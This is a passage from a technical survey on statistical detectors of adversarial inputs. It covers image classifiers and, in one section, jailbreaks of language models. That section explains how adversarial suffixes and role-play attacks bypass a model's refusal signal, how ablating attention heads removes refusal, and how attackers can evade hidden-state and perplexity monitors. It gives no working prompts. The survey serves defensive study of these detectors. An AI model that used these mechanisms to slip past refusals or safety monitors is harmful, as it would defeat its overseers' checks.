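Adversarial examples do not need high dispersion at the output layer, since the attacker removed it in 93% of cases with only a slightly larger perturbation. The attack is much harder when the detector uses the middle layers. Yang and colleagues report that the attack failed on 64% of images when ML-LOO used the interquartile range, and that the successful perturbations were more than three times as large as without a detector.

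Those perturbations are still small by the standards of the field. Their average L₂ distance is 1.07, while changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common budget, gives a distance of 1.74.

The 36% success rate is also probably an underestimate. The attacker considered the interquartile range non-differentiable, so they minimised the standard deviation instead and converted the detector's threshold to match by assuming normally distributed scores. The interquartile range is about 1.35 times the standard deviation for a normal distribution, but only 0.14 times in the eight-pixel image with an outlier. An attacker using this conversion can spend effort shrinking outliers that the detector ignores. The interquartile range is the difference between two of the sorted scores, so it has a gradient almost everywhere, and a better attack could use that gradient directly.

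## Hidden states of language models under adversarial prompts

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can add, delete or replace tokens, but can't change a token by 3%, the way one can change a pixel's value. Each layer produces one vector per token, called a hidden state. Many detectors use only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model computes the start of its response.

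Most recent studies look at jailbreaks, prompts that get a chat model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The best-known optimisation attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens called an adversarial suffix to the request. It searches for tokens that make the model more likely to begin its response by complying. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) compares this search to the way image attacks maximise the probability of a chosen output. Other jailbreaks rewrite the whole request, for example as a role-play.

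Adversarial changes to a prompt are not limited to a small norm. A suffix can be longer than the request, and a person can usually see it. There is also no single wrong class, because the response is a sequence, and a model may open with "Sure" and then refuse. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used a classifier to grade each response from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.65 or more as successful attacks.

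Attacks on text classifiers resemble attacks on image classifiers more than adversarial prompts do, because each altered text has a natural original and a correct label. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) fitted a density to the hidden features of BERT, an older language model, and used it to detect film reviews in which an attack had replaced words. The detector's AUC was 0.977 against one such attack.

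### Topic, wording and attack

A jailbreak differs from ordinary text in its topic, its wording and its effect on the model, so a fair comparison also needs harmful requests without an attack and harmless requests that resemble them.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed that a detector can easily learn the wording of harmful requests. They trained a support vector machine on the last layer's hidden state at the last token to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. They then had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.5% on the original test data but 20.6% on the rewritten AdvBench requests, because the detector wrongly flagged about four in five of them as harmful. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy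 rose to 96.0%.

The detector had mostly learned how the harmful requests were phrased. It also responded to single words and raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". None of these requests contained an attack, so a detector like this could score well on jailbreaks without measuring the attack's effects.

Wang and colleagues also found that a naive Bayes classifier that only counts short word sequences did nearly as well on the original data. This is weaker evidence, since two methods can do well on an easy task for different reasons. Training also did little to stop the detector from relying on phrasing, because the harmful and harmless examples came from different datasets.

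Better-designed comparisons vary the factors separately. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) used harmful and harmless prompts, each with direct and adversarial framing. A small neural network on the final-layer hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.98. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) added harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Such requests are also hard for detectors to classify. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), harmless prompts on sensitive topics shifted towards the harmful distribution in layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B.

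### The refusal direction

The simplest statistic is a hidden state's position along one direction. To find the direction, researchers subtract the average hidden state of harmless requests from that of harmful requests and scale the result to length 1. Suppose the averages are (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction is then (1, 0), and a jailbreak with a hidden state of (2, 5) scores 2, which is closer to the harmless average's score of 1 than to the harmful average's 4. This statistic ignores the jailbreak's second coordinate, 5, even though it is unusual for both groups.

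*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) extracts a refusal direction from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layer 14 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. It compares ordinary instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful attacks on the same requests. Pairing each refused request with a successful attack on it keeps the topic constant but discards most of the data, since about 10,000 attack samples left only 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

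They then traced the direction back to attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between tokens. For each head, they estimated the density of its contribution in each group and measured the overlap, ∫ min(p₁, p₂). They counted an overlap below 0.5 as a real difference. For two normal distributions with equal spread, an overlap of 0.5 means the averages are 1.35 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

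Some attention heads, mostly in early layers, contributed to refusal on plain harmful requests but much less under attack. Suppressing eight of them made the model comply with most requests it normally refuses. Other heads, in the middle layers, contributed more under attack. Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's internal signal of harm without erasing it. However, these middle-layer heads also responded strongly to the attack's template, and the three groups of requests did not include harmless ones in the same template. Part of the signal could therefore come from the template.

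The effect on these directions also depends on the attack. *HARC* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction separately. DAN, a role-play attack, lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. PAIR, which uses another model to refine the prompt, lowered the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal. CodeAttack lowered both, so its prompts lay close to harmless ones. Once the model began to respond, both signals returned strongly for DAN and PAIR but only moderately for CodeAttack. Detectors that keep running during the response could use this. *TrajGuard* (2026), for example, computes Mahalanobis distances to harmless and malicious regions token by token as the model writes.

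### Mahalanobis distance with images and text

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested the Mahalanobis distance on LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text. With 414 harmless examples as the reference, the distance in layer 16 separated jailbreaks from other harmless examples with an AUC of 0.994. But the same statistic had an AUC of 0.977 on embeddings from FLAVA, a model that wasn't used to answer the prompts. Most of the separation on this benchmark therefore doesn't depend on how LLaVA processed the attack, and may come from the topic or format of the inputs.

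A score based only on distance from harmless data is also high for any unfamiliar input. The main detector instead subtracts the distance to the nearest malicious dataset from the distance to the nearest harmless one, so a higher score is more suspicious. An unusual but harmless prompt at distances of 30 from harmless data and 34 from malicious data scores −4. A jailbreak at distances of 12 and 9 scores 3, even though it is closer to the harmless data than the harmless prompt is.

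The layers were chosen using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with almost identical wording. A small network was then trained to compress the hidden states to 256 numbers. The test data was more varied and included a type of attack absent from the training set. In layer 16, the AUC was 0.986, with 97.2% of malicious inputs detected and 15.2% of harmless ones flagged. The best FLAVA classifier had an AUC of 0.617, so hidden states seem to matter more on varied data, though the FLAVA classifiers were also simpler.

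The compression network may reintroduce the problem with wording, because its training groups examples by dataset. The detector also failed on attacks that spread a harmful request over several conversation turns, until it had five to ten examples of them.

### Unfamiliar attacks and strict thresholds

Other tests of transfer found larger losses. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained classifiers on hidden states from nine kinds of attack and tested them on a tenth kind. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often below chance. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets in turn, using layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. The best average AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.918, and results varied more with the dataset than with the type of classifier. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.912 in a similar test. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) reports that adding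 a classification instruction to the prompt improves transfer, but it does not claim that the classifier then measures true harmfulness.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, compared four detectors that use hidden states or gradients, on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreaks. They studied manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK) in the most detail. In each layer, MTK ranks reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the k nearest harmless ones. For k = 3, if the nearest harmless references rank first, third and seventh among all references, the average is 3.67. MTK then checks whether the sequence of averages over the layers is unusual for a harmless prompt.

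On Llama-3, MTK had an average AUC of 0.962 over the twelve families. With the threshold set on harmless prompts from real users, it detected an average of 74.2% of jailbreaks at a nominal 5% false positive rate but only 17.4% at 1%. Across all four detectors and four models, the highest average detection rate at 1% was 41.6%. When Tehabsim and colleagues instead set MTK's 5% threshold on curated instructions, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the real user prompts.

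In their most informative control, they tested MTK on 850 different harmful requests with and without suffixes from an attack called SAA. At the 5% threshold, MTK detected 0.7% of these prompts on Llama-3 with the suffix and 96.9% without it. On Llama-2, the rates were 11.2% and 93.5%. On these two models, the detector therefore responded to the harmful request, and the suffix hid it. On Mistral, MTK detected nearly all the prompts with or without the suffix.

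*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced the detector, reports that jailbreaks move back and forth between the harmless and malicious references from layer to layer. The SAA prompts don't seem to fit that description on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna. Compared with harmless prompts, they had fewer malicious references that were closer than their nearest harmless ones.

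The reference prompts also affect which attacks MTK detects. Replacing 200 of its 800 malicious references with SAA-like prompts raised SAA detection on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered the average detection rate for the other eleven attack families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered that average from 47.2% to 9.5%.

These tests used published attacks, and Tehabsim and colleagues note that attackers who know about a monitor can evade ones that use hidden states.

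### Which tokens drive the response

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much a suffix contributes to the last token before the response. An attention layer's output at that position is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. Their dominance score for a group of tokens is

D = ⟨contribution of the group, total output⟩ / ‖total output‖².

If the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request contributes (0, 1), the total is (3, 4). The suffix then scores 21/25 = 0.84 and the request scores 4/25 = 0.16. The scores of all the groups add up to 1.

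An experiment on Gemma2-2B compared GCG suffixes with random strings, unrelated sentences, formatting instructions, demands for a harmless opening and handwritten jailbreaks. In the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any other kind. This comparison controls for odd wording better than one with ordinary text would, because some of the other suffixes were just as unnatural.

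The contribution also helps cause the attack to succeed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the few formatting tokens just before the response almost always stopped the attack, while blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped it only occasionally. In layer 20, suffixes with higher average dominance tended to work on more requests (rank correlation 0.55). The trend remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only on attempts that the model refused, so high dominance is not just a result of the attack succeeding.

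*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) found that most tokens in an adversarial suffix contribute substantially to the attack, but that a minority can be removed without weakening it.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention to the harmful words in the request falls as the attack proceeds, and describes this as universal across models and methods. But Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found in *Beyond Suffixes* that when the optimised tokens come before the request, most layers still attend more to the request, even in successful attacks. A detector that looks for attention moving to the end of the prompt could therefore miss attacks placed at the start.

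Attributions also depend on which output they explain. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) placed an instruction to comply before each prompt and computed gradient-based attributions for that instruction. The difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts was clearest for the first token of the response and less clear when averaged over the first five or ten.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave each token. If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Suppose a prompt has 90 such tokens followed by a suffix of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only 20, but that of the suffix alone is 10,000. Windowed perplexity therefore scores short stretches of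 text separately.

Early GCG suffixes were gibberish, and perplexity filters caught all of them in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). The filters also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Perplexity measures odd wording, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good". Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237, while the typo "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

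In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, windowed perplexity had nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the other detectors. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, while no detector based on hidden states or gradients caught more than 10% of them on any model. But its average AUC over all twelve families was between 0.52 and 0.60, because many jailbreaks are fluent text.

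Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, looked for a change partway through the prompt. At each token, they measured the model's uncertainty about the next one, standardised it against the system prompt and added up the excess:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

With k = 0, standardised values of −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 give running sums of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. A single odd word adds little, but a long run of uncertain tokens pushes the sum past the threshold. The test set contained 1,012 suffix attacks and as many harmless prompts, chosen to control for perplexity. On Llama-2-7B, the AUC was 0.88, and 79.6% of the alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity.

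### Comparison with image classifiers

Several findings about images also hold for text. For example, detectors can have high AUCs but perform poorly at strict thresholds, and they transfer unevenly between attacks. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies local intrinsic dimensionality to prompts, where it is as hard to interpret as it is for images. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) found that the intrinsic dimension of a prompt's hidden states rises when the tokens are shuffled and closely follows how surprising the text is. A high value may therefore reflect odd wording, much as it may reflect closeness to the decision boundary in images.

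The layers that best separate adversarial from ordinary inputs may differ between types of model. Siddiqui and Breuel's maps of image networks showed the clearest separation in late layers, whereas the vision-language study found it in the middle layers. Results for text are inconsistent, however. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that separation increased with depth in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

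Sensitivity to noise worked well for Roth and colleagues, but a similar test is less reliable for adversarial prompts. JailGuard alters a prompt several times and checks whether the responses diverge. In the vision-language study, it had an AUC of 0.778 on LLaVA and 0.440 on Qwen2.5-VL, which is worse than chance. The researchers found that the responses don't diverge when an attack fails every time or succeeds every time.

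These studies did not directly test other image results on jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues found that attribution scores are more spread out on adversarial images, but the work on suffixes measured how much a group of tokens contributes, not how spread out the scores are. None of the studies repeated Lu and colleagues' experiment, which varied how far an attack continues past the point of success. For suffixes, such an experiment could compare attacks that stop when the compliant opening is barely the most likely one with attacks that continue until it is almost certain.

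## Whether a successful attack must leave a statistical difference

The hidden-layer detectors for images and prompts mostly rely on some version of the same argument:

1. An attack succeeds by moving an input out of the natural distribution.
2. This move changes some statistic of the network's hidden layers.
3. That statistic therefore marks adversarial examples as such, whichever attack produced them.

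The conclusion that a successful attack must leave a statistical difference goes far beyond what the experiments show, since they usually measure what one attack does to one network. Ma and colleagues, for example, took the high local intrinsic dimensionality of Carlini–Wagner examples as support for a claim about adversarial regions in general, and that claim also covers attacks nobody has tried.

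Even if every attack changed some hidden-layer statistic, there might be no single statistic that could be used to detect them all. One attack might disturb an early layer and another a late layer.

Whether an attacker can avoid leaving a trace also depends on the perturbation budget. Suppose a network's logit for "cat" exceeds its logit for "dog" by 6 on a natural image, and a perturbation can lower that lead by at most 2 per unit of distance. With a budget of 3.1, "dog" can lead by at most 0.2, so every successful attack leaves a near-tie. With a budget of 6, "dog" can lead by as much as "cat" originally did, so a successful attack no longer has to leave a near-tie.

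### Leaving the natural distribution

Grosse and colleagues' argument that adversarial data must differ from natural data does not establish that attacks have to leave the natural distribution. Gilmer and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the data manifold, or on an approximation of it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) restricted an attack to images that a generative model of MNIST digits can produce. The attack succeeded every time, with perturbations about 1.46 times as large as those of an unrestricted attack. The model only approximates real digits, so some of these images may still be unusual. Even so, it seems that an attack can fool a network without leaving the manifold, but needs larger perturbations to do so.

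A difference can also come from the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial digits vary more than natural ones along the principal components with the least variance. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced this and traced it to the borders of the images. Natural digits are almost always black there, so the last 74 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance, and an attack that brightens the border even slightly stands out. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10, and they could make adversarial examples on MNIST that left those components unchanged.

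### Statistics under adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detection statistic. If it succeeds, the statistical difference is avoidable, at least for that network and budget. Failure is much weaker evidence that the difference is unavoidable, because a better search might have succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tested. In five cases, the average size of the perturbation changed as follows:

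| Detector | Data | L₂ distance, ordinary attack | L₂ distance, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout variance | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout variance | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Second network that reads a hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

On MNIST, evading kernel density or dropout variance nearly doubled the distance, and people could begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, evading dropout variance took about five times the usual distance, but the changes were still imperceptible.

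Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 even against the ordinary attack. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image, whereas Feinman and colleagues had usually found the opposite for an attack of the same kind. Carlini and Wagner used a ResNet and chose the wrong class in advance, which may explain the reversal. Even the direction of the difference therefore depends on the set-up. They concluded that there are "no known intrinsic properties" that distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary images. Ten failures support that wording, but they can't rule out a property that nobody has tested.

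A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality also failed against an attack that was not designed to evade it. Athalye and colleagues made high-confidence adversarial examples with a perturbation limit of 0.015, slightly less than 4/255, and reduced the network's accuracy to 2%. The detector classified 97% of these images as natural, compared with 98% of unaltered test images. They ask whether high dimensionality is a fundamental property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. Their result and Lu and colleagues' experiments with different confidence levels both support the by-product explanation.

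A tiny perturbation can greatly change the Mahalanobis distance. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) used this distance to separate in-distribution CIFAR-100 images from out-of-distribution CIFAR-10 images. Changing the CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255 reduced the AUC from 0.980 to 0.413. One image's distance fell from about 2,800 to about 600, below the typical CIFAR-100 distance of about 1,000. The AUC for a relative version, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes, fell only from 0.971 to 0.718. These attacks had to change only the distance, which is easier than changing it while also causing a wrong label.

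Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, tested whether adversarial examples could match the natural distribution in every hidden layer at once. They used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, on which Gao and colleagues' MMD test detected ordinary attacks every time when given 30 to 50 images. When an attack with a budget of 0.03 matched only the 5th layer, an MMD test on that layer flagged 3% of batches of 100 images, but the same test on the 14th layer flagged every batch. Each single-layer attack they describe left a statistical difference in some other layer, though the layer varied with the attack.

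When the attack matched all layers, it still fooled the network on 97% of images. No layer's test flagged more than 3% of the batches, below the nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. A test that trains a classifier to separate the two groups flagged at most 6% of batches of 300.

As Kaya and colleagues gave the match more weight, the share of batches of 300 that Gao and colleagues' test flagged fell from 20% to 6% and then to 0.3%, while the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 97% and then to 58%. A small difference between the two distributions remained at the middle setting. With 1,000 adversarial examples for tuning and another 1,000 for testing, the test detected the attack 78% of the time, with 4% false alarms. A defender would therefore need a very large supply of adversarial examples to detect the difference.

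The same examples also weakened four detectors that examine one image at a time. The table gives a partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates below 20% and which Kaya and colleagues rescaled so that 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Projected gradient descent | Attack that matches all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Gaussian mixture for each class | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Roth and colleagues' noise test | 0.71 | 0.65 |
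| Raghuram and colleagues' neighbour test | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Only kernel density fell almost to chance. The noise test lost relatively little, and the neighbour test had already done poorly against projected gradient descent.

### From a reliable detector to a robust classifier

Experiments like these can rule out only one statistic at a time. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to check claims about any detector by comparing them with what robust classifiers can do.

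His definitions use a distance d, a natural input x with true label y, and a function f that assigns labels. A detector is a function f that can also reject an input.

- The risk is the share of natural inputs that f gets wrong. Rejecting a natural input counts as an error.
- The robust risk at distance ε is the share of natural inputs for which f(x̂) ≠ y for at least one x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.
- The robust risk with detection at distance ε is the share of natural inputs for which f(x) ≠ y, or for which at least one x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε receives a label that is neither y nor "reject".

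Suppose a detector mislabels 4 of 100 natural images and rejects another 3. For 13 of the remaining images, it accepts and mislabels some point within ε. Its risk is 7%, and its robust risk with detection is 20%. Rejecting a natural image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything has a robust risk of 100%.

Tramèr proves that a detector with risk α and robust risk β at distance ε yields a classifier with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂ like this:

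1. It runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector gives a label, outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, it searches the points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, it outputs a random label.

Suppose the detector is reliable on a natural input x, meaning that it labels x correctly and accepts no point within ε of x with a wrong label. An attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away.

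- If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- If the detector rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
- Any accepted point x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x, so its label is correct too.

The classifier therefore correctly labels every x̂ within ε/2 of any input on which the detector was reliable. Its risk on natural inputs is no higher than the detector's, because it repeats every label the detector gives.

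A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the natural cat is at 0 and the natural dog at 10, and the detector accepts "cat" from −1 to 1 and "dog" from 9 to 11 and rejects everything else. An attacker has to move the cat by 9 before the detector accepts it as a dog, so detection is reliable at ε = 8. If the attacker moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches within 4 of that point, from 0 to 8. It finds only accepted cats and answers "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 5, a search within 5 reaches both accepted cats and accepted dogs, so the answer could be wrong.

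Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. Suppose it accepts an x̂ that is within ε of x and has the wrong label. Then every point within ε/2 of x̂ has that wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust at x. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but this argument works only if a midpoint exists, which is true for L₂ and L∞ distances but not for every metric. The detector also rejects natural images near a decision boundary, so its accuracy on natural images can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

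### What detection claims imply

Few papers report a robust risk with detection, but it is at most the sum of the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the error rate on natural inputs. On CIFAR-10, Raghuram and colleagues' detector had a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of at most 19% against adaptive attacks with an L₂ distance of up to 4, and the network's error rate was 5%. The sum is 44%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. The reduction turns this into a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

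He applied this check to 14 detectors. The table shows seven that use statistics covered in earlier sections:

| Detector | Data and distance | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L₂ 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L₂ 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L₂ 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
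| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Tramèr's explanation is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks and the others probably used adaptive attacks that were too weak.

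The two exceptions are Roth et al. and Jha et al. The 66% figure for Roth et al. presumably reflects their attack that took the noise into account. The three error rates in their main result add up to only 4.9%, which would imply a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the 79% in the table. A claim that passes the check can still be false, since Hosseini et al. found adversarial examples nearly as stable under noise as natural images.

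Robust classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8/255 and an accuracy of 93.68% on natural images. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. The network from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper scores 44.04% on the same test. These robust accuracies are upper limits, because a stronger attack can lower them. One entry's robust accuracy fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% under a more specific attack.

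By the reduction, a claim to detect attacks reliably at 16/255 now has to be compared with the best classifier's robust accuracy, 73.71%. Lee and colleagues' figures still look too good by this standard, because they imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, a larger budget than the one used for the 73.71% figure.

Robust classifiers are also less accurate on natural images. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 reach 82% to 94%, compared with 99.44% for an ordinary reference model, and adversarial training still lowers accuracy substantially when the architectures match. The classifier in Tramèr's proof loses no natural accuracy compared with the detector, so a reliable detector that preserved an ordinary network's accuracy would imply a way to get robustness without this loss.

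### What the reduction leaves open

The classifier in the proof may be far too slow to run. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down by up to four of the 255 brightness steps, the search has 9³⁰⁷² candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Someone could therefore accept a strong detection claim and still argue that very slow classifiers may be much more robust than fast ones.

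Tramèr can't rule this out, but he considers it unlikely because robust classifiers seem to lack data more than computing power. Adversarial training already achieves 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the errors appear on new images. The search adds computation but no data. Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, also fit the reduction well. One classifier has a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed detector reaches 37% at 8/255. (This is weaker support than it seems, because extra computation clearly does help with certification.)

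The definitions also assume a worst-case attacker. An image counts as a failure if even one point within range goes undetected, whether or not any known attack would find it. A detector that catches 99% of examples from projected gradient descent may still be unreliable in this sense. Tramèr treats results on fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case. This standard is fair for a paper that claims to detect adversarial examples in general, but not for one that describes a particular attack.

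The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of an adversarial patch's size does not obey it. The proof is also of little use for jailbreaks, because they have no fixed perturbation budget.

The reduction also does not rule out a universal difference. A perfect classifier could detect every successful attack by flagging each image that the network labeled differently, though it would also flag the network's ordinary mistakes. People seem to classify slightly altered images correctly, so the necessary information must still be in the pixels. But the reduction makes it implausible that a simple statistic from an ordinary network's hidden layers recovers this information against every attack, since that would nearly solve robust classification.

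### The case for statistics that are not universal

A statistic can still be useful if it makes attacks harder. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout variance the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and the adaptive attack on ML-LOO needed perturbations more than three times as large as usual. Detection can also add to the protection from adversarial training. Kaya and colleagues attacked a robust network with the method that matches all layers. With perturbations limited to 0.03, the attack succeeded on only 42% of images, and Gao and colleagues' test flagged 37% of batches of 300. With a limit of 0.07, the attack succeeded on 82% of images, and the test flagged 46% of batches.

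Many attackers may also be unaware of the detector or lack access to the network. Li and colleagues mention a "gray box" setting in which the attacker has the classifier but not the detector's design. In that setting, dropout variance caught 95% of Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10. When Kaya and colleagues made their examples on one ResNet-50 and used them against another, only 46% succeeded, and the best single-layer test flagged 84% of batches of 100.

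But keeping a detector secret gives little protection if the attacker can guess its type. Carlini and Wagner also attacked detectors whose parameters they treated as unknown, by training their own copies on separate data. On MNIST, 90% of the examples made to evade dropout variance on the copy also worked on the target network, and 98% did when the perturbations were 15% larger. The high-confidence examples that evaded local intrinsic dimensionality required no knowledge of the detector.

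A statistic can also be worth measuring just to learn what known attacks do. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended local intrinsic dimensionality as a defence. They found that certain attacks raise it on certain networks, which remains true even though other attacks don't. Anyone who cites this finding needs to name the attack, the network, the budget and the confidence level.

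## Error rates, rare attacks and disagreement between studies

Even when the attack, network and budget are fixed, a statistic's usefulness depends on how many false alarms a defender can accept. Li and colleagues compared four detectors on CIFAR-10 and reported the AUC and the detection rates at three false positive rates. The table shows their results for two attacks. The noise test is Roth and colleagues' log-odds method, and the neighbour test is Raghuram and colleagues' joint test on class counts.

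| Attack | Detector | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | Kernel density | 0.945 | 6.8% | 46.4% | 91.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.947 | 22.0% | 66.8% | 85.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Noise test | 0.955 | 59.1% | 83.9% | 90.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Neighbour test | 0.968 | 30.9% | 72.6% | 95.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | Kernel density | 0.791 | 1.8% | 14.8% | 28.5% |
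| Projected gradient descent | Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.777 | 9.3% | 31.7% | 44.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | Noise test | 0.963 | 5.9% | 81.9% | 99.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | Neighbour test | 0.962 | 19.1% | 78.9% | 99.9% |

Kernel density can have an AUC of 0.945 against Carlini–Wagner and still miss 93% of the examples at a 1% false positive rate, because false positive rates below 1% can add at most 0.01 to the AUC. Given the detection rates in the table, false positive rates up to 10% add at most 0.065. The remaining 0.88 or more comes from thresholds that flag more than 10% of natural images.

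The AUC can also rank detectors in the wrong order for a defender who needs few false alarms. Against Carlini–Wagner, the neighbour test has a higher AUC than the noise test but detects about half as many examples at a 1% false positive rate. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet, the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 0.945 against the same attack but detected 0% of the adversarial examples at that rate.

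*Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) gives the same figures for these four detectors and adds a detector of its own. Its network has random weights, so the hidden-layer outputs for one image vary from pass to pass. The detector measures how far these outputs are from those of training images in the predicted class. Against projected gradient descent, its AUC is 0.971, barely above the noise test's 0.963. But at a 1% false positive rate, it detects 81.3% of adversarial examples, while the noise test detects only 5.9%. At a 10% false positive rate, the noise test detects more, 99.9% compared with 91.7%.

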